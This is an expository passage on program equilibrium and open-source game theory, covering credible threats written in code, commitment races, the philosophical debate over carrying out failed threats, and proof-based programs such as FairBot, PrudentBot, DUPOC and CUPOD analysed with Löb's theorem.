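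A spouse who comes alone therefore meets the same aggression whether they intend to cooperate or to be aggressive. "Voluntary" means that players can refuse to be read, but they can still be punished for refusing. Constant programs may lack this privacy, because if programs can analyse one another's code, an opponent can distinguish CooperateBot from DefectBot.

### Payoffs that need a shared coin

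The commitment theorem also covers payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs can't achieve. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players can fight over a prize or give it up.

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The minimax value is 2 for each player. The best fair arrangement is for one player, chosen by a coin toss, to fight while the other relinquishes, which gives each an average of 5. Players who randomise separately can't do this. If each fights with probability *p*, each averages 2*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 8*p*². This is highest at *p* = 5/8, where each averages 3.125. The average is below 5 because both fight about 39% of the time and both relinquish about 14% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also give 3.125 as the limit for Tennenholtz's programs in a more complicated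 version of the game.

In a repeated game the players could take turns. In a game played once, they need to correlate their random choices so that one relinquishes exactly when the other fights. A public coin toss would not be enough without commitment, because a player assigned to relinquish would get 2 by fighting and 0 by relinquishing.

In the proof, the players create the coin themselves. Each player submits a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action. In this game, the plan could be that Row fights if the coin shows less than 1/2 and Column fights otherwise. If the two plans are the same, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. With 0.7 from Row and 0.6 from Column, the sum is 1.3, so the coin shows 0.3 and Row fights. If the plans differ, or a player names no plan, both players use their fall-back actions.

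Neither player can bias this coin. If Column's number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then so is the fractional part of the sum, whatever number Row picks. If a player names a different plan, the opponent plays a fall-back action drawn from the minimax mixture. Here that action is to fight, so the deviator gets at most 2 instead of 5. The same argument works for any joint plan that gives each player at least the minimax value. For two players, the commitment theorem covers the same payoffs as the folk theorem for repeated games, including those that players reach by taking turns.

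The proof works only if the devices cannot read everything. If Row's device could see Column's number before choosing its own, Row would always win the toss. Similarly, if the fall-back action has to be random, an opponent's device that could read the result of the draw might escape the punishment. Kalai and colleagues therefore exclude devices that react to these choices. They also suggest a cryptographic alternative for a contract in which each player secretly picks 1 or 2 and the outcome depends on whether the choices match. Each player openly submits a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. The player who submitted it can easily show how many prime factors it has, but in practice nobody else can find out. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* instead gives every program a shared sequence of random numbers along with the other programs' code.

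Devices also have to be visible to affect the opponent's choice. Kalai and colleagues cite Katz and Shapiro's argument that delegating a decision to an agent could not really change the equilibrium if the other side could not observe the arrangement. Fershtman and Kalai later found that even unobserved delegation can change payoffs drastically if one considers only perfect equilibria.

A more practical difficulty is the number of equilibria. Two players who name different plans punish each other, even if either plan would have made both better off. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect people to settle on the same plan by talking beforehand, even if the talk isn't binding.

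The joint coin can also make punishment harsher when there are more than two players. In the game with the runner and the guards, guards who tossed separate coins could push the runner's average payoff no lower than 3/4. If they used a joint coin that the runner couldn't see, they could stand together at a random door and catch the runner half the time. This would lower the runner's average to 1/2, so the players could sustain agreements that gave the runner as little as 1/2.

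## Whether a threat written in code is credible

A threat is credible if its target has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out. The threatener can choose a punishment that will be worth inflicting when the time comes, as subgame perfection requires in a repeated game, or give up the ability to do anything else. Thomas Schelling explored the second approach in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) credits Schelling with showing that someone who wants to deter another person may gain by being irrational, having fewer options or lacking information.

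If nobody can change a program after it is submitted, a player who submits one gives up the option not to punish. The punishment clause runs whenever its trigger fires, even if the player would no longer want it to.

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme version of the idea in 1960, in a passage that *Air Force Magazine* reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a computer connected to hundreds of sensors across the United States and to a device that could destroy all human life. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device, so nobody would have to give an order that nobody would want to give after an attack. Kahn meant the machine as a caricature and argued against building one because, if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people and kill them "too automatically".

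### An entry game

A small game shows the difference between wanting to carry out a threat and being bound to do so. An entrant decides whether to enter a market. If it enters, the incumbent firm can accommodate it or start a price war. The entrant's payoff is listed first.

| | Incumbent accommodates | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Entrant enters** | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |

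Suppose first that there are no programs, and that the incumbent responds after seeing what the entrant does. Once the entrant is in the market, the incumbent gets 2 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so it accommodates. The entrant expects this and enters. The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans to fight, but it is not subgame perfect, because the incumbent would not want to carry out that plan if the entrant did enter.

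Now suppose that the incumbent can submit ToughBot, a program that always fights. The argument that ToughBot deters entry has four premises:

1. ToughBot does what its text says.
2. The text that the entrant reads is the text that runs.
3. The entrant learns of the threat in time.
4. The entrant can still respond to it.

If all of these are true, the entrant compares −1 with 0 and stays out. Each premise can fail.

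A computer follows the text of a program exactly, but the text may not express what its author meant. Kahn considered his Doomsday Machine an "ideal" deterrent against direct attack only if one ignored "coding errors". An author who mistypes a trigger may submit a program that punishes everybody or nobody, and a reader who overlooks the mistake will expect the wrong response. A Hudson Institute paper lists six features that Kahn wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. Code that nobody can change is inexorable, but that also makes it impossible to control after someone finds an error.

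An incumbent could show the entrant ToughBot and run SoftBot, which always accommodates. The rules of the program game exclude this bluff, because the computer gives each program the code that it will actually run for the other player. Without such a computer, the entrant needs other evidence that ToughBot will run. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that making agents reveal their source code may be impractical. They also distinguish devices that fix a player's action from devices that penalise a player who breaks a commitment. A penalty makes a threat credible only if it is large enough. An incumbent that forfeits a deposit of 2 if it accommodates will still accommodate, because it ends up with 0, whereas fighting would leave it with −1. The deposit has to exceed 3 to make fighting the better choice.

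In a program game, the entrant's program reads ToughBot's source code, but the entrant's programmer has already decided how that program will respond. If the programmer has submitted EnterBot, which always enters, ToughBot's threat cannot prevent entry. A threat in code can therefore deter a programmer only if the programmer expects it or sees it published before choosing a program.

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, illustrates the importance of belief with a chemist from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. The police leave the chemist alone because they think he would blow himself up if they came near him. The chemist explains that having the means to do so protects him only because the police believe he has the will to use them. Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, a parody of Kahn's machine, is another example. The Soviet Union has switched on its doomsday machine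 but has not yet announced it, so the machine deters nobody.

An entrant that has already submitted EnterBot, or has spent its money and cannot withdraw, can't respond to the threat and will enter however well it understands it. Both firms then get −1 against ToughBot.

### Publishing first and submitting at once

If the incumbent publishes ToughBot before the entrant's programmer chooses, all four premises can hold. Any program the entrant submits either stays out and earns 0 or enters and earns −1, so the entrant stays out and the incumbent gets 4.

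Publishing the program makes the threat consistent with subgame perfection, which ruled it out before. The incumbent now decides before the entrant, so only the entrant has a decision left after publication, and its best reply is to stay out. An unconditional program is enough in this game, but Zhu and colleagues observe that no unconditional commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

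The firm that publishes its program first has the advantage. If the entrant publishes EnterBot before the incumbent chooses, the incumbent gets 2 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so it accommodates and the entrant also gets 2.

If both firms submit at once, neither programmer has seen the other's code. The entrant can still submit a program that reads the incumbent's code and responds to it. CautiousBot, for example, enters if the incumbent's code is SoftBot and otherwise stays out. OutBot always stays out.

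| | SoftBot | ToughBot |
|---|---|---|
| **EnterBot** | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |
| **OutBot** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **CautiousBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |

EnterBot and SoftBot form a program equilibrium, and so do CautiousBot and ToughBot. In each pair, neither firm could do better by switching programs. Whether the incumbent's threat works therefore depends on which equilibrium the programmers expect. If the entrant's programmer thinks the incumbent will submit ToughBot with probability *p*, EnterBot earns 2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p* on average, which is better than staying out if *p* is below 2/3. Writing a more aggressive program does not raise *p*, because the entrant's programmer will not see it before choosing.

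In this table CautiousBot never earns less than EnterBot or OutBot. But an incumbent that expects CautiousBot will submit ToughBot, which leaves the entrant with 0, while one that expects EnterBot will submit SoftBot, which gives the entrant 2. The entrant therefore does better if the incumbent believes that the entrant's program ignores threats. This fits Schelling's point about lacking information, applied to the target of a threat, because a threat has no effect on a program that ignores its opponent's code.

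### Commitment races

Each side can therefore gain by committing first, which creates a *commitment race*. In Chicken, if one driver publishes StraightBot, which always goes straight, the other does best to swerve and get 1 rather than crash and get 0. The first driver then gets 4. If both drivers commit to going straight before either sees the other's program, they crash and get 0 each.

Kahn described such a race in a variation on his doomsday machine. The United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and a computer well informed about world affairs would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Kahn expected that the Soviet Union would build its own machine at once and that a "hectic race" to publish a code first would follow. He thought the two codes would almost certainly be incompatible, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from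 building a doomsday machine.

Even when the programmers submit simultaneously, each still has an incentive to commit first. If Row's programmer works out that Column will submit StraightBot, Row's best reply is to swerve. Row would have done better to be known as somebody who submits StraightBot without first working out what Column will do, because then Column would have had to adapt. Column can reason in the same way. Each driver wants to be the one whose choice the other treats as settled, so predicting the opponent carefully can be a disadvantage.

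Conditional programs reduce the danger of a crash, because a CliqueBot swerves when it meets its copy. But the drivers can still disagree about which program text to use, since a text can specify actions that favour either driver. If each submits the text that favours them, the texts differ and the cars crash. Talking beforehand only partly solves this, because each driver has a reason to announce a favourite text first and then stop listening.

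### Why Chicken is the harder test

CliqueBot in the prisoner's dilemma avoids most of these difficulties, because defecting is the punisher's best action anyway. Even if Row has already published DefectBot, Column loses nothing by replying with CliqueBot, so the dilemma is a misleading example of a credible threat.

In Chicken, suppose instead that Row publishes StraightBot before Column submits a program. If Column submits the Chicken version of CliqueBot, the texts differ, both cars go straight and Column gets 0. SwerveBot, which always swerves, would earn Column 1. Column therefore does better without the punishment clause, and a Row who foresees this will publish StraightBot. The clause deters Row when both players submit at once, but not when Row can publish first.

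Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) defines a sincere threat as one that commits its maker to a retaliatory act that would leave both parties worse off than if the maker did not carry it out. In the game of Chicken, a threat to go straight if the other driver does meets this definition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a threat to defect against a defector does not, because the punisher gains by defecting.

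With simultaneous submission, a programmer who removes the punishment clause from the Chicken version of CliqueBot gets at most 1 instead of 3, because the text has changed and the other CliqueBot goes straight. This protects the clause even though carrying out the punishment would hurt the programmer too. In the repeated game, Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein made harsh threats credible by having players punish anyone who failed to punish. CliqueBot achieves something similar with one comparison, because it treats a missing clause as an offence. CautiousBot gives the incumbent a similar reason to submit ToughBot, since an incumbent that switches to SoftBot drops from 4 to 2.

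### Stricter tests of equilibrium

Several refinements of Nash equilibrium discard equilibria that rely on implausible threats. One of them, subgame perfection, excludes no program equilibrium when players submit their programs simultaneously, because they make no later decisions. The Chicken equilibrium, with its mutually harmful crash, is therefore subgame perfect.

A *strict* equilibrium is one in which a player who changes to any other choice loses by it. Two matching CliqueBots meet this condition in both the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. Each earns 3, and any other text earns at most the minimax value, which is 1. The equilibrium therefore survives small mistakes. Suppose that the opponent submits CliqueBot with probability 1 − *e* and some other program by mistake with probability *e*. In the prisoner's dilemma,

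- CliqueBot earns at least 3(1 − *e*) + *e* = 3 − 2*e*, because it defects against the mistaken program and defection earns at least 1
- any other text earns at most (1 − *e*) + 5*e* = 1 + 4*e*.

CliqueBot is the better choice whenever *e* is below 1/3. In Chicken the two bounds are 3 − 3*e* and 1 + 3*e*, which give the same limit.

The equilibrium is strict because the programs compare texts. If an opponent responds only to what a program does, a player can add a comment to the code and earn as much as before, so the equilibrium is not strict. Strictness also requires that both players get more than their minimax values. In the entry game, an entrant can always secure 0 by submitting OutBot, so no equilibrium in which the entrant stays out can be strict.

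Another test discards actions that are *weakly dominated*, meaning that some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. In the entry game without programs, accommodating weakly dominates fighting, because the two earn the same if the entrant stays out and accommodating earns 3 more if it enters. If the entrant enters by mistake with probability *e*, accommodating earns 4 − 2*e* and fighting earns 4 − 5*e*, so accommodating is better for any *e* above zero.

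In the program game, the comparison changes because the entrant's action can depend on the incumbent's code. Against CautiousBot, ToughBot earns 4 and SoftBot earns 2, so SoftBot does not dominate ToughBot. No other program does either, because an entrant could submit a program that stays out against ToughBot's exact text and enters against any other. ToughBot then earns 4 and any other text earns at most 2. ToughBot still earns more if mistakes are rare. The incumbent's payoffs lie between −1 and 4, so if mistakes occur with probability *e*, ToughBot earns at least 4 − 5*e* and any other text earns at most 2 + 2*e*, which leaves ToughBot ahead when *e* is below 2/7.

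Weak dominance cannot separate sensible threats from foolish ones here, because no program in the prisoner's dilemma's program game is weakly dominated, not even CooperateBot. For any program, there is an opponent that cooperates with that program's exact source code and defects against everything else. Against this opponent, the program earns at least 3 and every other program earns at most 1.

### Can it be rational to carry out a failed threat?

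A program written to fight has no choice about fighting, but people who make threats can usually choose whether to carry them out. Philosophers have disagreed about what a rational person should do after a threat has failed. Most of the debate concerns nuclear deterrence, where retaliation might kill millions of people and accomplish nothing.

Kavka considers a defender who, to prevent a terrible offence, probably has to form a real intention to retaliate against innocent people. The intention would very likely work, and retaliation would do about as much harm as the offence, or less. But if the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka argues that it is right for this defender to form the intention and would be wrong to fulfil it, because intentions can have effects apart from the acts they lead to. Here the main effect is to prevent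 the offence, and therefore the retaliation. A defender who wants to have the intention may have no wish to retaliate.

Kavka also reaches the paradox that a rational and morally good defender cannot intend to retaliate, because they know there would be conclusive reasons against it. Someone who does not treat those reasons as conclusive is not moral, and someone who does, but is disposed to retaliate anyway, is not rational. The defender can vow to retaliate, but Kavka considers this only an attempt to form the intention. Writing code avoids the obstacle, because a programmer can type a punishment clause without becoming a person who would carry it out.

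Gauthier's *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) defends the rationality of retaliation. People who judge every act by its consequences at the time cannot make sincere threats, he argued, and so do worse by their own standards than people who can. He concluded that we should choose dispositions by their expected results and judge acts by the dispositions they express, so if it was rational to become somebody who retaliates, it is rational to retaliate. MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) sets out an objection by Mark Vorobej: a retaliatory disposition is the best one to have before an attack but not after it, so a person who chooses dispositions by their results should switch once attacked. Gauthier answered that the threatener had already taken the possibility of failure into account when choosing the disposition. MacIntosh replies that deterrence was still possible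 when the threatener made that choice, but no longer is after the attack. He proposes instead that the threatener should come to prefer retaliating, so that retaliation serves the new preference.

The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sided with Kavka. He thought Gauthier was wrong to derive a verdict on the act from a verdict on the intention. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two acts, so one can be right and the other wrong without contradiction. Lewis also considered the argument, on Gauthier's side, that to give yourself an intention you would have to give yourself a desire to fulfil it, so fulfilling it would be a way of getting what you want. He answered that such a desire would not fit with the rest of your desires, so acting on it would be rational only in a minimal sense. He doubted that any of this applied to actual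 US nuclear policy, and he called the paradoxical case "completely bogus" as a description of it.

Gauthier later withdrew his defence of threats. In *Assure and Threaten* he judges whether keeping a commitment is rational by comparing the outcome with that of never having made it. Suppose a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane if her neighbour stops helping, and the neighbour stops anyway. She needs the lane, so without the threat she would have maintained it alone, and carrying out the threat leaves her worse off than that. A sincere promise to help a neighbour with the harvest in return for help passes the test, because both farmers do better than if they had harvested alone. By this standard, an incumbent that fights an entrant after a failed threat acts irrationally, since it gets −1 and would have got 2 if it had never threatened. Gauthier notes that this result comes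 from considering single threats, and that a standing policy, such as a firm's policy of retaliating against price cuts, raises further questions.

Gauthier still held that it could be rational to do something that harms you because you had intended to. His example is Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a rich scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. The money arrives before you have to drink. Kavka thinks that drinking would be irrational and that you therefore cannot form the intention. Gauthier thinks that you should drink, because you will be better off than if you had never formed the intention. He adds that anyone would accept being strapped to a couch overnight, with a time lock set to release the toxin into their mouth, if the scholar would pay for that instead. Making up your mind to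 drink would earn the same million with less trouble.

Submitting a program is more like making retaliation automatic than like deciding to retaliate if attacked. Lewis notes that the paradox of deterrence does not arise when retaliation is automatic, because there is no second act to judge. Brams and Kilgour think Gauthier's reasoning about deterrence is sensible only if the retaliator has made a binding commitment in advance. An incumbent that publishes a program has only one decision to assess. Suppose it expects the entrant to read ToughBot in time and stay out with probability *q*, and otherwise to enter. ToughBot then earns 4*q* − (1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 1 on average. SoftBot earns 2 if the entrant enters, so ToughBot is the better choice when *q* is above 3/5.

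## What counts as provocation when only code can be seen

A punishment clause can deter others only if its author has decided what triggers it. In a repeated game, the trigger can be something the other player has done. Axelrod called a strategy provocable if it defects promptly after an uncalled-for defection by the other player, as tit-for-tat does in the next round.

This definition assumes that the players have already made some moves, but two programs that read each other's code act at the same time. Each program has the other's source code to go on, rather than a defection to answer promptly, and may or may not be able to work out from that code what the other will do. "Uncalled-for" is the hardest part of the definition to apply here. In a repeated game, a defection is uncalled-for if nothing the other player did earlier provoked it. If two programs defect because each predicts that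 the other will, no earlier move shows which of them started it.

The trigger for punishment can be the wording of the opponent's code, what that code will do to the program reading it, or what it would do to somebody else. In each case, the program must be able to tell a cooperator from a defector. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* considers programs that receive only partial information about each other. If both players can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but plays whichever action they like, and neither randomises, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the base game, because a program cannot punish a defection it cannot detect.

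### Wording, conduct and third parties

CliqueBot responds to the exact text of its opponent's code, so a stray space in an otherwise identical copy of itself is enough to make it defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) contrasts it with *behavioural* programs, which treat two opponents alike if those opponents provably act alike towards everybody.

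FairBot responds to what the opponent will do to it, cooperating if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defecting. Its proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe programs encoded as numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so Barasz and colleagues call it *unexploitable*. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

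FairBot can also work by simulating how the opponent's program would act against it and copying that action. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so in *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) has the program skip the simulation and cooperate with a small probability *e* each time it runs. When two copies meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates this way, and every program above it copies that action. If *e* is 0.05, this takes 19 simulations on average.

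Oesterheld compares this program to tit-for-tat, because it "starts" by cooperating and then copies what the opponent did in "the last round". Suppose that an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma defects with probability *q*. Each defection gains it 2, for an average of 2*q*. With probability (1 − *e*)*q*, FairBot sees a defection in its simulation and copies it, which lowers the opponent's payoff by 3. When both defect, the opponent gets 1 less than these two amounts imply, so defecting often is no better than defecting rarely. Defecting therefore gives no advantage if 3(1 − *e*) ≥ 2, or *e* ≤ 1/3. Tit-for-tat needed a continuation probability *d* of at least 2/3, and here 1 − *e* takes the place of *d*.

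With this method, the program occasionally cooperates with a defector, so DefectBot earns 1 + 4*e* against it, or 1.2 if *e* is 0.05. But simulation also works on programs that are hard to prove anything about, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives a large neural network as an example.

PrudentBot also checks how the opponent would treat another program. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 5, whereas FairBot cooperates with it and earns 3.

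Barasz and colleagues think that PrudentBot is right to defect against CooperateBot, and give a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, the patient and the virus are in a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays the part of CooperateBot. Yet nobody would feel obliged to go out and spread the virus because it hadn't mutated. Barasz and colleagues add that this would change if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, since one might then negotiate with it. On this view, an opponent's cooperation deserves a reward only if it depends on what the other player does.

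A program like FairBot needs a test involving a third party to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If a program uses only proofs about how its opponent will treat it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, just as CooperateBot does. The program has the same evidence about both opponents, so it must treat them alike.

The DefectBot test also needs stronger axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano Arithmetic contained a contradiction, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate too. Kurt Gödel proved that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that FairBot defects here. PrudentBot therefore runs this test with an extra axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

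A program can base its move on how its opponent treats a third program. TrollBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and JustBot only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. Neither checks how the opponent will treat it, so both are exploitable. For example, a program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else earns 5 from JustBot, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. Barasz and colleagues point out that a program can punish or reward any feature of an opponent's code, even an arbitrary one, though they would not expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally.

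### Five programs against four opponents

The following table shows how these programs act in the prisoner's dilemma. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and the action of the program on the left comes first. One opponent is a CliqueBot with an extra space in its code.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot with an extra space | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | D, C † | D, D | D, D | D, D ‡ |
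| **FairBot (proof)** | C, C | D, D | D, D | C, C |
| **FairBot (simulation)** | C, C | D, D § | D, D § | C, C |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C † | D, D | D, D | C, C |
| **TrollBot** | C, C | D, D | D, D | D, D ‡ |

† The opponent threatens nobody.
‡ The opponent would have cooperated if the program on the left provably did.
§ The program on the left cooperates instead with probability *e*.

CooperateBot is the only opponent that threatens nobody, since its code contains no instruction to defect. CliqueBot defects against it because its code differs from CliqueBot's own, and PrudentBot defects because CooperateBot would cooperate even with DefectBot. PrudentBot's response resembles repeated-game strategies that punish players who fail to punish. It gives the programmer of a CooperateBot a reason to add a punishment clause, since the program scores 0 against PrudentBot without one and could score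 3 with the right one.

FairBot's code contains an instruction to defect, but it runs against CliqueBot and TrollBot only because they defect. TrollBot defects against FairBot because FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it punishes FairBot for answering defection with defection.

One rough way to test whether a defection is unprovoked is to check whether the program would also defect against CooperateBot. When FairBot meets the CliqueBot with the extra space, both defect. The CliqueBot would also defect against CooperateBot, but FairBot would cooperate with it, so only FairBot's defection depends on being mistreated. The test does not assign blame between the two CliqueBots that differ by a space, because each would defect against CooperateBot. Both authors wanted to cooperate, and each program responds to a harmless difference in spelling.

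### The burden of proof

A program that bases its decision on proofs needs a default for when it finds none. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares two programs with opposite defaults. Both search every possible proof of up to *k* characters. DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with this limit on proof length. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") cooperates by default.

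If CUPOD can consider only proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects. CUPOD never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that its opponent will defect. DUPOC needs a proof that its opponent will cooperate before it cooperates, so it is never exploited.

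If *k* is large enough, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate, even though CUPOD looks like the kinder program. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members at several talks what two DUPOCs would do, about 95% guessed that they would defect. The usual reasoning is that each program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on without end. On that reasoning, no finite proof could exist, so both searches fail and each program defects by default.

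Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, shows why this is wrong. Suppose that a proof system can show that a certain statement would be true if the system could prove it. The theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. Critch had earlier shown that a version of this also holds for proofs of limited length. For two DUPOCs, the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

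1. Construct a sentence *S* that means "if *S* has a proof, both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard way of constructing sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose that *S* has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *S* has one. Together with *S*, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Each program finds that proof and cooperates.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if *S* has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what *S* means, so they amount to a proof of *S*.
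5. Since *S* has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The programs avoid the endless regress because the proof refers to itself instead of listing each level of reasoning. For two CUPODs, the same argument works with "defect" in place of "cooperate". A proof that both defect would make both defect, so such a proof exists, and each program finds it. Each program is correct that the other defects, and neither would have defected against CooperateBot. By the replacement test, each defection is therefore a response to the other, and neither program started the conflict.

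Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would exploit CUPOD, but could not prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves the conjecture for a particular proof system, for every *k*. In that system, an axiom states that one of the symbols C and D stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length, and the same swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD.

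DUPOC searches for a proof of "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC", and CUPOD searches for a proof of "DUPOC defects against CUPOD". Swapping the letters C and D turns each sentence into the other, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had proved that it would cooperate. That can't happen if the proof system proves only true statements, so both searches fail. DUPOC therefore defects and gets 5, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. Critch and colleagues had considered an argument from symmetry but pointed out that a proof checker might not treat the two letters alike. The new result avoids this objection by using a proof system that treats them alike, so it doesn't settle the question for every proof system.

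CUPOD loses to DUPOC because its cooperation is hard to prove. DUPOC cooperates only if it can verify within its limit that its opponent will cooperate, so it may defect against a tangled program that would cooperate, just as it does against DefectBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* gives an example of a simple program that may also be too hard to verify. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DUPOC only because its search fails. To verify this, DUPOC would have to prove, within *k* characters, that a search of all proofs of up to *k* characters finds nothing. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. If it doesn't, DUPOC defects against a program that cooperates with it.

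A program can also defect pre-emptively, as DIMCID does when it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". It defects against its own copy and against CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* uses Löb's theorem to show that it also defects against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Critch and colleagues had thought that DIMCID would cooperate with it. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects", and DIMCID would respond by defecting. Since a proof of its defection would cause the defection, Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, and DIMCID defects.

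### Hostile code that will not run

FairBot's instruction to defect never runs against a program that provably cooperates with it, so a player who submits such a program loses nothing by the instruction. The instruction can still seem like a provocation because it removes the gain from switching to DefectBot, as CliqueBot's instruction does. A punishment clause therefore threatens any player who might submit a program that triggers it, even if the player never does.

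The programs in the table respond to such a clause differently. FairBot ignores it unless it will run against FairBot. CliqueBot accepts only a clause worded exactly like its own. PrudentBot defects against any opponent that would not punish DefectBot, and TrollBot defects against any opponent that would.

TrollBot shows what goes wrong when a program treats all punishment as provocation. It defects against any program that defects against DefectBot. That includes DefectBot, which defects against itself. It also includes TrollBot, so two TrollBots defect against each other. Any rule that defects against every opponent with a punishment clause has the same problem, because the rule is itself a punishment clause.

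The wording of a clause also doesn't show whether it protects a fair agreement. In Chicken, Tennenholtz's programs can use the same clause to protect either mutual swerving or an agreement that gives Row little more than the minimax value. To decide whether to resent the clause, a programmer has to look at the agreed actions it enforces. The programmer also needs some standard of fairness, since even the unequal agreement leaves Row better off than the punishment would.

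### Who defected first

With three players, a program also has to decide whom to punish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* uses a game in which players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can cooperate, which changes no payoffs, or punish player 2 or 3 by transferring 3 from that player to the other. The table lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

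| | Player 1 cooperates | Player 1 punishes player 2 | Player 1 punishes player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both others cooperate** | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 3, 9 | 6, 9, 3 |
| **Only player 2 defects** | 3, 11, 3 | 3, 8, 6 | 3, 14, 0 |
| **Only player 3 defects** | 3, 3, 11 | 3, 0, 14 | 3, 6, 8 |
| **Both others defect** | 0, 8, 8 | 0, 5, 11 | 0, 11, 5 |

If all three cooperate, each gets 6. Player 2 can get 11 by defecting alone. If player 1 punishes player 2 or player 3 defects in response, but not both, player 2 still gets 8. Defecting is unprofitable only if both happen, which leaves player 2 with 5. The same is true for player 3. But once player 3 has defected in response, player 1 faces two defectors, and if it punishes player 3 by mistake, player 2 gets 11.

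Programs that compare texts can tell which player changed, because the punisher still has the agreed text. Programs that simulate their opponents can use only the opponents' behavior. Oesterheld's program runs a single simulation, which is enough with two players. With three, it cannot just simulate both opponents, because each simulation can start two more. If *e*, the probability that a program acts without simulating, is below 1/2, the process may never end.

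Player 1 could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random. Suppose that player 2 defects and player 3 defects in response. Player 1 then sees a defection whichever opponent it simulates. If it sees player 2 defect, player 2 may have defected first or may be responding to a defection by player 3 in a further simulation. If player 1 always punishes the player it sees defect, it punishes players 2 and 3 half the time each, ignoring the small effect of *e*. The two punishments cancel out on average, so player 2 gains 5 by defecting and loses 3 from player 3's response, for a net gain of 2.

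Watching player 2 more often does not solve the problem either. To deter player 2, player 1 would have to simulate player 2 with a probability at least 2/3 higher than that of simulating player 3, but to deter player 3 it would have to do the reverse. Having player 1 punish the player it did not see defect fails for similar reasons.

This difficulty does not arise in a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator gives everybody 1 and each defector keeps 2. In this game, a program can simulate one randomly chosen opponent and copy its action, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if *e* is at most 1/3. The program does not have to identify who defected first, because defecting in response hurts both of the other players.

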